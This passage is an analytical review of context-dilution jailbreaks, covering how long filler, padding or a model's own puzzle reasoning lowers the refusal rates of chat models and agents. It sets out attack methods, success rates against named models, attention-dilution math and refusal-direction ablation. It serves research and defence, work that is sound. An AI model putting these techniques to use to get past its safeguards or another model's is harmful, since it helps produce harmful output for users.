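Shah and colleagues recommend that services handling long documents put the user's query at the end. This takes little work and makes sense when the service knows which words are the query and which are the document. But if a user pastes in one block of text, the service would have to find the harmful request before it could move it. Harmful requests can also succeed at the end. Every request in the experiment by Kim and colleagues came last, and many still succeeded when there was an adversarial instruction at the top.

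### Why longer is not always worse

Kim and colleagues describe three phases as a prompt grows. The attack first peaks at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then becomes less effective, then rebounds near the maximum length. The pattern is clearest in Llama-3.1-70B. With the adversarial instruction and harmful dialogues, the success rate was 3% with no dialogues, 49% with two, 0% with 16 and 85% with 512, which filled the context window.

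The rebound is much less general than this description suggests. Only two of the six models rebounded strongly, one of the largest and one of the smaller ones. Qwen2.5-7B rebounded to 87%, but Qwen2.5-14B reached only 14% and Qwen2.5-72B only 4%. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B finished at zero.

The early weak point depended on the filler. With essays, it usually came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, much later than with dialogues. Kim and colleagues link this delay to the number of exchanges in the prompt, because an essay uses many tokens without adding a question and an answer. They also filled the window with 128 long, 512 medium or about 2,000 short harmful dialogues. The choice of dialogue length affected when the decline began, but the final rate on Llama-3.1-70B stayed between 80% and 88%.

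They relate the decline to the general loss of ability in long prompts. Another possible explanation is that the filler dilutes the attacker's own instruction, which sits at the top of the prompt and gets further from the request with every added dialogue. Results with a second, more aggressive instruction give this explanation some support. With no dialogues, that instruction succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 87% on Llama-3.1-70B. With 64 dialogues, or about 16,000 tokens, the rates fell to zero and 2%. Testing harmless tasks in the same prompts would show how much of the decline came from lost ability.

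The rebound needs a separate explanation, since it also occurred with the neutral instruction. With that instruction, the success rate of harmful dialogues on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4% at half length to 78% at full length. Dilution cannot be the cause there either, because nearly all the text was harmful. Both models had reached the end of their context windows, where their behaviour may become erratic in general. A judge that looks mainly for acceptance or rejection might then count some confused answers as successes.

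Kim and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. Essays raised the attack's success rate from about 16% to 49% at a fairly short length, but the rate was below 1% in the longest prompts. The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B, with a rate of 44% at about 8,000 tokens and zero at 128,000. Someone who tested only the longest prompts would have concluded that essays made both models safer.

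The same problem affects the reassuringly high scores of newer models. Fu and colleagues tested only two lengths of filler, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, so they would have missed a weak point at 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. There is no direct evidence that the newer models have one, and it may not arise without an adversarial instruction.

### Agents with padded tasks

Hadeliya and colleagues varied the kind, position and length of the padding in tests on agents. They used the easiest versions of tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, which give the agent step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that any failures would be due to the padding and not to the difficulty of the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual text related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks, and they placed it before or after the task.

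With GPT-4.1-nano, scores on harmful tasks were highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other tasks. Related text helped the attacker less than unrelated fiction did, the reverse of what Shah and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found in chat models. Hadeliya and colleagues had expected that text about subjects such as fraud might prompt more refusals.

The poor result with other tasks as padding resembles the confusion between questions in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. However, some of these tasks were harmful, so the padding was not strictly harmless and may itself have caused refusals.

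Position also had a different effect than it did in the browser agent. For GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, scores on harmful tasks fell sooner when the padding came after the task, leaving the task near the start. Hadeliya and colleagues think the agent then has to attend across a large gap between its instructions and its current step. Putting the request first can help an attacker while the model can still do the work, but in a very long prompt it may only make the agent lose track of the task.

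This loss of ability is the reason that refusal rates alone are misleading. A rough estimate of how much harm an agent does is

harmful tasks completed ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × ability

where ability is the score on harmless tasks at the same length. For GPT-4.1-nano, whose refusals rose while its ability halved, this gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% with no padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 24% with 200,000 random tokens after the task. That is a threefold fall, which matches the fall that Hadeliya and colleagues measured on harmful tasks. The estimate is crude, because agents can earn partial credit and the score on harmless tasks already includes any over-refusal. Even so, lost ability seems to account for more of the fall than the extra refusals do.

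Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate alone would mislead a reader in the opposite direction. It fell far enough to suggest that the agent had become much more dangerous, but the agent's ability had fallen to zero by 200,000 tokens, so the estimated number of completed harmful tasks is also zero. The abstract and the results section disagree on how far the refusal rate fell, but the estimate is the same with either figure.

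A model is most dangerous at lengths where it has begun to refuse less but can still do the task. Grok 4 Fast began to refuse less after about 5,000 tokens, and its ability fell steeply between 50,000 and 100,000. Before that drop, its score on harmful tasks stayed close to the unpadded level, so the fall in refusals did not clearly increase the harm it completed.

GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the most padding it could handle in these tests. Hadeliya and colleagues tested it on harmless tasks only up to 10,000 tokens, partly because of the cost, so its ability at longer lengths is unknown. They also had to use a different judge for GPT-5, because it often offers a harmless alternative when it declines a task, and the smaller judge used for the other models didn't count those answers as refusals.

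Near the end of the context window, the agents behaved differently from the two chat models that rebounded. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused more as it approached its limit, and its score on harmful tasks returned to about the level it had without padding. GPT-4.1-nano refused less with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, but by then it performed about equally badly on harmful and harmless tasks.

A refusal rate also doesn't show when an agent refuses. An agent that stops halfway through a harmful task counts as having refused, even if its first steps have already done some of the damage. Some agents called at least one tool, for example to search for information, before they refused. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew as the padding got longer, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

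## Why does attention to the request fall as the text grows?

A harmful request tends to lose attention in a long prompt because it shares a fixed total of attention with the filler. A simple formula shows how fast the request's share can fall. Real models follow the formula only loosely, and most measurements of attention during jailbreaks come from attacks that don't use long harmless text.

### The attention share in one head

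At each step, an attention head compares a vector for the current position, called the query, with a vector for each token so far, called the key. The score of token *i* is

s_i = (q · k_i) ÷ √D

where *D* is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) ÷ [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n)]

The exponential makes every weight positive, so even an irrelevant token gets a little weight. The division makes the weights add up to one.

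Suppose the harmful span has *m* tokens and the filler has *N*. All the filler tokens have the same score *s*, and all the harmful tokens score *d* points higher. The attention share of the harmful span is then

m·exp(s + d) ÷ [m·exp(s + d) + N·exp(s)]

The common factor exp(s) cancels, which leaves

attention share = m·exp(d) ÷ [m·exp(d) + N]

If *d* is 3, each harmful token gets about 20 times the weight of a filler token, so a 20-token request has as much weight as about 400 tokens of filler. The table shows how that request's share of attention changes as the filler grows. The last column gives the value of *d* that would keep the share at 67%.

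| Filler tokens | Harmful share | Attention share with d = 3 | d needed for 67% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 9.1% | 67% | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0% | 17% | 5.3 |
| 20,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 7.6 |

In the longest prompt, the request still gets about 20 times as much attention as its length alone would give it, but 98% of the head's attention goes to the filler.

The last column follows from writing the formula as a ratio:

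attention on the request ÷ attention on the filler = (m ÷ N)·exp(d)

If *N* grows tenfold, exp(d) must also grow tenfold to keep the ratio the same, so *d* must rise by ln 10, or about 2.3. With a million filler tokens, *d* would have to be about 11.5.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, derive the same logarithmic requirement. They also cite an earlier proof that, if the scores stay fixed, adding any token lowers the softmax weight of every existing token. Their alternative to softmax gives a weight of exactly zero to tokens that score below a threshold, so adding irrelevant text need not reduce the weight on the relevant part. The dilution therefore comes from softmax and does not occur in every form of attention.

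### How large the gap can be

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that a model with a finite vocabulary has limited attention scores, so the weight on every token must approach zero as the input grows. The model could in principle offset longer text by giving the request higher scores, but only up to that limit.

How soon this matters depends on the spread between a head's highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread on about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across the heads of Gemma 7B, so a gap of 3 is plausible for an ordinary head. With a spread of 5.69, the 20 harmful tokens would get only 23% of the attention among 20,000 filler tokens, even if they had the highest score and all the filler had the lowest.

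Individual heads differed widely, though. The largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and a gap of that size would keep about 98% of a head's attention on the request even with a million filler tokens. The proof therefore doesn't imply that every head largely stops attending to the request within today's context windows. Safety depends on the gap in the heads that contribute to refusal, which measurements on program code can't establish.

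Some models also adjust their scores for length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, analyse a family of methods, including ones used in Qwen and YaRN, that multiply all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length or a power of it. If the factor is γ·ln n and the original gap is *g*, then

exp(γ·g·ln n) = n^(γ·g)

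In the example above, the request would then keep its share of attention in long prompts if γ·g were 1, and would lose it more slowly than before if γ·g were between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues prove that a simplified model has the same kind of threshold. Attention spreads out almost evenly below the threshold, and each token attends almost only to itself above it.

This scaling partly offsets dilution, but it shifts attention towards whichever tokens already score highest. It therefore helps a model detect a harmful request only if the request scores higher than the filler. Attention sharpening has the same limit as a defence.

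### Why a fall is not guaranteed

The formula treats the gap *d* as fixed while the filler grows. In a real model, added text can raise or lower *d* because it changes the queries and keys. In a model that reads from left to right, filler after the request can change the query that the model compares with the request's keys, but it cannot change those keys. Filler before the request can change both the query and the keys.

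*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which attention to a passage cannot rise as the text grows. The passage's share of attention is *S* ÷ (*S* + *R*), where *S* is the sum of exp(score) over the passage's tokens and *R* is the same sum over all the other tokens. If lengthening the text neither raises *S* nor lowers *R*, the share stays the same or falls.

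Both conditions could fail. Filler that made the harmful words stand out might raise *S* enough to offset the extra tokens. Shen and colleagues therefore write that softmax alone does not prove attention to a passage must decline. They also need a separate assumption to link lower attention to unsafe behaviour, because "attention is not itself compliance".

Shen and colleagues' own experiments measure behaviour, and they test a safety rule instead of a harmful request. A user gives an agent a task with a rule attached, such as making a backup before deleting a file, then talks about other things and later asks the agent to resume the task. After about 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation, GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs. The figure was 1.0% after a short conversation, and also after the long one if the user repeated the rule. So a short passage can have less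 effect on a recent model's behaviour even while it is still in the context window. Diluted attention is one possible reason, but the experiments did not test it.

Attention doesn't always fall smoothly. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) tracked the share of attention that LLaMA2-7B, an older model, gave to the system prompt during conversations. The share stayed almost constant while the model wrote each answer and dropped from one turn to the next. If attention had been spread evenly, the share would have declined steadily with every new token, so the structure of the added text evidently mattered as well as its length.

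The formula also leaves out position. Some models use a method called ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the current position. In such a model, a request at the start of a long prompt loses attention both because there are many filler tokens and because it is far away. This could help explain why the models tested by Shah and colleagues refused less often when the request came first, although the Llama and Qwen models they used encode position differently.

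### When one competing passage is enough

Scores in real filler aren't uniform. Most tokens may be irrelevant to the current query while a few score very high, and those few can take much of the attention. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case, assuming one relevant item whose score has an upper limit and *N* distractors whose scores are drawn independently from a normal distribution.

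If a single distractor scores as high as the relevant item, the relevant item can get at most half of the attention. A longer text has more distractors, so it is more likely to contain one that scores this high. Suppose the relevant item scores four standard deviations above the average distractor. The chance that at least one distractor scores at least as high is about 0.6% with 200 distractors, 6% with 2,000 and 47% with 20,000.

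To keep this risk low, the relevant item's lead over the average distractor must grow roughly in line with

σ·√(2·ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the distractors' scores. This grows more slowly than the ln N in the earlier formula, but only because it covers a single strong competitor. The combined weight of many weak distractors is a separate problem, and a model has to overcome both.

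Ghaffari and colleagues tested the idea by hiding a sentence with a secret code among other sentences and asking Gemma-3-4B for the code. With up to 400 sentences of generic filler, or about 5,400 tokens, the model was always right. They then used 50 filler sentences and gave some of them the same wording as the sentence with the secret code, but a different code. One decoy reduced accuracy from 100% to 67%, and two reduced it to 33%. Each figure comes from only 15 prompts, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

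This result counts against the simplest version of the dilution argument. Attention to the code may have fallen as the generic filler grew, but enough remained for the model to find it. The problem came from text that competed directly with the relevant sentence.

This fits Shah and colleagues' suggestion that related filler takes more attention from a harmful request than unrelated text does. But the comparison is loose, because each decoy was a possible wrong answer to the question, whereas a harmless article on a related subject doesn't contain a different request. Finding a code is also a different task from recognising that a request is harmful.

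The mathematical assumptions are also only approximate. The measured attention scores did not follow a normal distribution in either Gemma-3-4B or Llama-3-8B. Still, the highest distractor scores in Llama-3-8B were within 7% of the predicted scale for 20, 50 and 100 sentences.

### Attention measured during jailbreaks

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention to the harmful span directly. They took 100 AdvBench requests and four models: Gemma2-9B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B v0.2. For every head, they added up the weights on the request at the moment the model was about to write its first word, and compared the total with the same request sent alone:

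attention ratio = attention on the request with surrounding text ÷ attention on the request alone

A ratio of 0.3 means that the request gets 30% of the attention it would get without the other text.

The main experiment used an attack that adds a suffix to the request and optimises the suffix over 2,000 steps. On Gemma2-9B, the median ratio across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. It also fell sharply on the other three models. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so added length cannot explain the fall during the attack. In the simple formula, the fall on Gemma2-9B corresponds to a drop in *d* of about 2.2, which has the same effect as about nine times as much filler. The optimised suffix seems to have lowered the request's scores relative to the suffix's own scores.

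Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the text around a request, and with many-shot jailbreaking. They replaced random parts of the attacker's text with the letter "x". The more of the text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. Because of memory limits, their many-shot prompts contained only eight examples, far fewer than usual.

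None of these attacks is a context-dilution jailbreak. The suffix is mostly gibberish, the many-shot examples are harmful, and AutoDAN writes its text to change how the model treats the request. The experiments show that attention to a request can fall as an attack becomes more effective, but they don't show how much it falls when someone adds thousands of words of ordinary text.

They also don't establish that lower attention causes the model to comply. An attack could change how the model reads the whole prompt, with lower attention to the request as a side effect. Hu and colleagues found that two defences that alter the prompt, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, raised the attention ratio and lowered the attack success rate. But these defences also disrupt the attacker's text, which could stop an attack in other ways. A better test would change only the attention to the harmful request,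 without altering the prompt.

The idea that successful jailbreaks draw attention away from harmful words is older than these measurements. In *Feint and Attack*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2024) compared five attacks on two Llama-2 models, using all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The average attention on the verbs and nouns they treated as sensitive was about 0.009 for the least successful attack, which worked 29% of the time, and about 0.005 for the most successful, which worked 80% of the time. The five attacks differed in many other ways, and the measure did not separate the effect of prompt length from the effect of content. A longer prompt would usually lower the average weight per word even if it had no effect on safety.

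*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that attention to a harmful request fell relative to the rest of the prompt as a model's harmless reasoning grew longer. *LongGuard* found that attention to the unsafe span in six guardrails fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the input grew from 250 to 32,000 tokens. Over the same range, the formula with *m* = 20 and *d* = 3 gives a fall by a factor of about 50. One likely reason the measured fall is smaller is that it is an average over many heads, and heads with a large gap lose little attention.

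A small attention share doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost the information. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) warns that attention weights are an unreliable guide to how information moves through a model. Some tokens are attention sinks, which receive a lot of weight but pass on little about the content of the prompt. Other tokens may already have picked up information about the request in earlier layers, so a head can draw on it without attending to the request's own words. Whether the model can still use the request depends on how much of it survives in the model's activations.

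## How does dilution weaken the decision to refuse?

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on a signal that researchers can measure in its activations. In the best-studied case, a jailbreak in which most of the filler is the model's own reasoning, this signal weakened as harmless text accumulated. A model could fail to refuse because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm but doesn't act on it. Studies of other jailbreaks more often find the second cause, but few of them used long harmless filler.

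### The refusal direction

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called an activation, and each layer adds to those numbers. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the difference between two activations is a direction in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations just after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

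r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Whatever the two sets of prompts have in common cancels out. If *r* is scaled to a length of one, the strength of the refusal signal in an activation *h* is the product h · r. The researchers could then change the signal in two ways:

removing the direction: h becomes h − (h · r) r

adding the direction: h becomes h + αr

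Removing the direction, which sets the signal to zero for every prompt, made the models stop refusing most harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These effects are evidence that the signal causes refusals rather than merely accompanying them. Arditi and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes draw attention away from the instruction, an early sign of the link between attention and refusal.

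They caution that it is unclear what the direction means. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) later computed a separate direction for each of 11 groups of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled those for other refusals, such as refusals due to a lack of ability. Steering a model along any of the directions led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so a single direction is a usable measure of refusal even though it doesn't fully describe it.

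### Harmless reasoning as filler

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, first released in October 2025 and later revised, is the fullest study of how the signal weakens. It covers reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The attack puts a harmless puzzle before the harmful request. The model may then spend more than five minutes on the puzzle, producing most of the filler itself, so even a fairly short prompt can lead to heavy dilution. The paper calls the resulting loss of the internal signal "refusal dilution".

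A pilot experiment tested s1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 100 HarmBench requests. The model complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason longer. This is only loose evidence for dilution, because the change in prompt wording could itself have affected compliance. The prompts also contained no puzzle, so the extra reasoning was presumably about the harmful request. Fu and colleagues found the opposite trend in GPT-oss-120b, which was safer at higher reasoning settings, so what a model reasons about probably matters as well as how long it reasons.

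In tests on 100 HarmBench requests, the full attack succeeded 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% against o4-mini, 100% against Grok 3 Mini and 94% against Claude 4 Sonnet, all commercial models from 2025. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models succeeded 22% of the time against Claude 4 Sonnet and between 65% and 69% against the other three models. The researchers told the four developers about the attack before publishing, so the rates may not hold for later models.

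GPT-5-mini was harder to attack, and its results fit the dilution account less well. On 50 requests, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at the minimal reasoning setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. With so few requests, each rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the results show no steady effect in either direction. If long reasoning were the main reason the attack worked, the minimal setting should have protected the model. The paper argues that the setting and the visible length of the reasoning are related but distinct. That may be right, but then the results don't test the effect of length. Some of the success could also come from the wording of the prompts. Success rates can't separate these explanations, so the evidence for dilution has to come from measurements inside a model.

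### The evidence from Qwen3-14B

The researchers studied the mechanism mainly in Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model with 40 layers. They took the refusal direction from layer 25, where removing it reduced refusals the most.

| What the researchers changed or measured | Result | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed the direction on harmful requests | Attack success rose from 11% to 91% | Causal: refusal depends on the direction |
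| Added the direction on harmless requests | Compliance fell from 94% to 1% | Causal: the direction can produce refusal |
| Lengthened the puzzle reasoning from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens | The refusal signal fell for harmful requests and changed little for harmless ones | Causal for the effect of more reasoning on the signal |
| Measured attention as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens | Attention to the request fell relative to the puzzle, mostly in layers 15 to 35 | Correlational for the link between attention and the signal |
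| Disabled heads whose attention to the request fell with length | The signal weakened more than when they disabled random heads | Causal for the heads' role in the signal |

In the third experiment, every request had the same puzzle prompt, and the researchers cut the reasoning off at six different lengths. The signal was close to zero in the early layers and appeared after about layer 15. It fell as the reasoning got longer, most of all in the late layers. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern. Because the researchers set the length, they can attribute the fall to the additional reasoning, but not to length alone, since a model that has written 47,000 tokens is also further along in the puzzle than one that has written 1,000. Replacing the later reasoning with unrelated text of equal length would separate the effect of length from the effect of progress on the puzzle.

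They read the signal at the final input token, as is usual, and that choice may also have affected the result. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) traced the signal through 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and found that it peaked earlier in the prompt, then faded, and only partly recovered at the last token. A signal that is weak at the last token may therefore have been strong earlier in the prompt.

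The attention result is more interesting than the paper makes it. For each head, the researchers divided the attention on the request by the attention on the puzzle prompt:

attention ratio = attention on the request ÷ attention on the puzzle prompt

Both parts of the prompt stayed the same length, and only the reasoning after them grew. The softmax formula divides both by the same total, which cancels out:

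attention ratio = sum of exp(score) over the request ÷ sum of exp(score) over the puzzle prompt

Added reasoning tokens take attention from the request and the puzzle in equal proportion, so this alone can't change the ratio between them. The ratio falls only if the request's attention scores drop relative to the puzzle's. That must have happened in Qwen3-14B, perhaps because a model working on a puzzle attends more to earlier puzzle-related text. If so, the subject of the reasoning would matter more than the number of tokens, and the same number of tokens on an unrelated subject might lower the ratio less.

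For the last experiment, the researchers selected the 60 heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most consistently as length increased. Disabling six of these weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads did. The selected heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in deeper layers. Part of that difference is expected, because a head can only influence the layers after it.

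*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* concludes that the attack undermines a specific network of safety heads, but its experiment supports only the narrower claim that these heads help produce the refusal signal. The experiment disabled the heads, which removes everything they do, while the attack only changes what they attend to. It also measured the strength of the signal, not whether the model refused. A closer test would keep the heads' attention on the request during a long puzzle and check whether both the signal and the refusals came back.

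There is strong evidence that more harmless reasoning lowers the signal, and that lowering the signal far enough makes the model comply. The reasoning probably lowers the signal by drawing attention away from the harmful request, but the evidence for this is weaker. It's also unclear how much of the attack's success is due to the weaker signal. The 91% figure comes from removing the direction altogether, which is a more drastic change than the partial fall that reasoning causes, so it doesn't show that the partial fall is enough to make the model comply. Adding the direction back during a successful attack would help to show how much the fall matters.

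### What is different about reasoning models

A reasoning model's decision to refuse depends partly on its written reasoning. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. The steered model complied with 39% of them when its original reasoning was kept, 70% when the reasoning was removed, and 94% when it wrote new reasoning while steered. Without steering, the model complied with 48% when given this new reasoning.

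These results suggest another way a long puzzle could weaken refusal. When a model reasons about a harmful request, it can write down why it should refuse, and later steps can draw on that text. A model that has written thousands of tokens about a puzzle may have little such text to draw on, even if its activations still carry some of the signal. *Beyond a Single Direction* covers only one model and does not test long filler, so this is a conjecture.

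Some reasoning models also lose the signal before they have written anything. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families. On plain harmful requests, each reasoning model's signal was fairly similar to its chat counterpart's while the models processed the prompt, but it dropped sharply at the first token of the answer. Making DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B begin with a single safety-related word cut its attack success rate on the StrongREJECT requests from 37.4% to 4.5%, and the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version fell from 49.2% to 20.1%.

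These tests used no filler, so some of the weakness of refusals in reasoning models is not caused by dilution. But an early drop can't explain why the signal in Qwen3-14B kept falling as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. Both causes could operate in the same model.

The percentages in these two papers are hard to compare. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that the Llama version refused all 100 of its test requests from JailbreakBench, while *First Token Matters* reports that, before any intervention, the same model had an attack success rate of 45% on requests from the same benchmark. Different judges or different ways of generating the answers may explain the gap. The changes within each experiment are more informative than the starting levels.

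### Does the model still recognise the harm?

The model may gradually become less able to recognise the harm, as the word "dilution" suggests, or it may still recognise the harm but no longer refuse as a result. If the recognition remains, a developer could detect the attack by reading it directly, but otherwise would have to restore it.

Filler that follows the request can't change the activations or keys on the request's own words. If the model had detected the harm by the end of the request, that information is still there, and the failure must lie in how later steps use it. This applies to the attention measurements in Qwen3-14B, where the reasoning came after the request, and to the arrangement that worked best for Shah and colleagues, which put the request at the start. When the filler comes first, the model could fail to detect the harm.

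Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow every instruction. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for requests the model accepts. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply with it.

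To check that the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the instruction could cause harm. Normally a model answered no. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while steering it along the refusal direction generally left it at no. They also found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left a strong harmfulness signal.

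In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that a model that answers "no" to such a question has not refused anything. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making refusal words more likely. This weakens half of the test, because the refusal direction could promote the word "no", which is also the correct answer for a harmless instruction. The unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model's judgement was unchanged. The other half is more convincing, because steering along the harmfulness direction made the model say "yes", the opposite of a refusal word.

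### Attention heads that keep responding

Yin, Han and Li (2026) give the most detailed evidence that models still recognise harmful requests under attack, in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat under several attacks, including optimised suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking. They kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly and fulfilled under attack. About 10,000 attack attempts yielded 176 pairs of plain and attacked prompts for Llama 3 and 378 for Llama 2.

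They then measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction. Of the 416 heads examined in Llama 3, the attacks suppressed 21, mostly in the first few layers. Another 17, mostly in the middle layers, responded more strongly to the attacks than to the plain request. Another 80 distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about equally well with or without an attack. The heads in Llama 2 divided in a similar way.

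Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by pushing the heads' output away from refusal on plain harmful requests. Changing eight heads raised Llama 3's compliance from almost zero to 95.0%, and Llama 2's to 81.6%. Changing about 20 random heads produced compliance of only 4.0% and 10.2%. An attack can therefore succeed by disrupting a small part of the model, though the researchers don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

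The signal that survived an attack was weaker than the signal on plain harmful requests. Average activation in the middle layers fell to about 56% of its plain-request level in Llama 2 and about 72% in Llama 3. These averages ignore whether an activation points towards refusal or away from it, so they are a rough guide at best. Still, they are consistent with a signal that is diluted but not erased, since it can remain readable while being too weak to trigger a refusal.

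A larger problem is that the 17 strengthened heads may have been responding to the attack itself. Yin and colleagues traced the responses back to particular tokens and found that these heads and the suppressed heads reacted about equally to the words of the harmful request. The two groups differed in their response to the attacker's added text, which strongly activated the strengthened heads and strongly suppressed the others. An ordinary article or a puzzle contains no such text, so the strengthened heads might not respond in a context-dilution jailbreak. The 80 stable heads are better evidence that the model would still recognize the harmful request, but the study did not test them with long harmless filler.

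### Attacks that weaken recognition

Some jailbreaks also weaken the model's recognition that a request is harmful. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B under three kinds of jailbreak. Assigning the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal. Disguising the request as computer code suppressed both. PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. This last result is hard to explain if the model refuses whenever one signal passes a threshold.

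Once the models began to write harmful answers, the harmfulness signal returned, strongly for the persona and PAIR attacks and more weakly for the code attack. Chua and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising what it is producing, but too late to stop. But by then the model's input includes its own harmful text, so the signal is weak evidence of whether it recognised the request as harmful.

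Among the attacks in Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), "distractor" prompts are probably the closest to context dilution. They and poems tended to reduce the harmfulness signal the most, which supports the idea that surrounding text can weaken a model's recognition of harm. But these prompts did not have the highest success rates, so the size of the reduction predicts compliance poorly. Distracting text may also make a model worse at carrying out the request, which would lower the success rate for a different reason.

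Even if the harmfulness signal survives, it may be of little use to the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied an attack in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's answer. A monitor that read the harmfulness signal caught every harmful prompt under attack, with no false alarms. Adding the same signal to Qwen2.5-1.5B did not usefully repair its refusals, because the best settings restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful prompts but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones. An outside classifier can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so a successful monitor does not prove that the signal affects the model's behaviour.

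Most of these experiments used short prompts. For long ones, the most relevant evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did worse on long ones. Some of the standard designs average over all the tokens, which dilutes the signal in a simple way:

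average score = harmful share × score on the harmful span + (1 − harmful share) × score on the filler

If only 0.1% of a prompt is harmful, that part contributes almost nothing to a probe's average over the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues got better results on long prompts with a probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. This suggests that a large model's activations still mark the harm where it occurs, even when the average misses it. The same kind of averaging may weaken the model's own decision to refuse, although the probe results don't show that it does.

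*LongGuard* found that guardrails, whose only task is to recognise harm, miss much more of it as the harmful share of the input falls. This does not prove that dilution destroys recognition, because a guardrail could register the harm locally and still give the wrong label when it has to reach a verdict at the end of a long input.

Context dilution therefore seems more likely to keep the model from using its recognition of harm where the request appears than to erase that recognition completely, especially when the filler comes after the request. Researchers could test this by measuring the harmfulness signal at the last word of the request and at the end of the prompt while they add ordinary filler. If the signal stayed strong at the request but fell at the end of the prompt, they could copy the strong activation to the end and see whether the model refused.

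### When compression weakens refusal

A model can also stop refusing a request when it receives the same meaning in another form. Context compression turns text into a smaller set of activations so that long inputs need fewer computing resources. Developers usually train the compressor so that a model can reconstruct the original text or do well on later tasks, and this training doesn't reward the compressor for preserving whatever triggers a refusal.

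In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested two compressors, ICAE and ARC, on four older open models. The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests, first for the researchers' own test set and then for HarmBench.

| Model and compressor | Own test set: plain / compressed | HarmBench: plain / compressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
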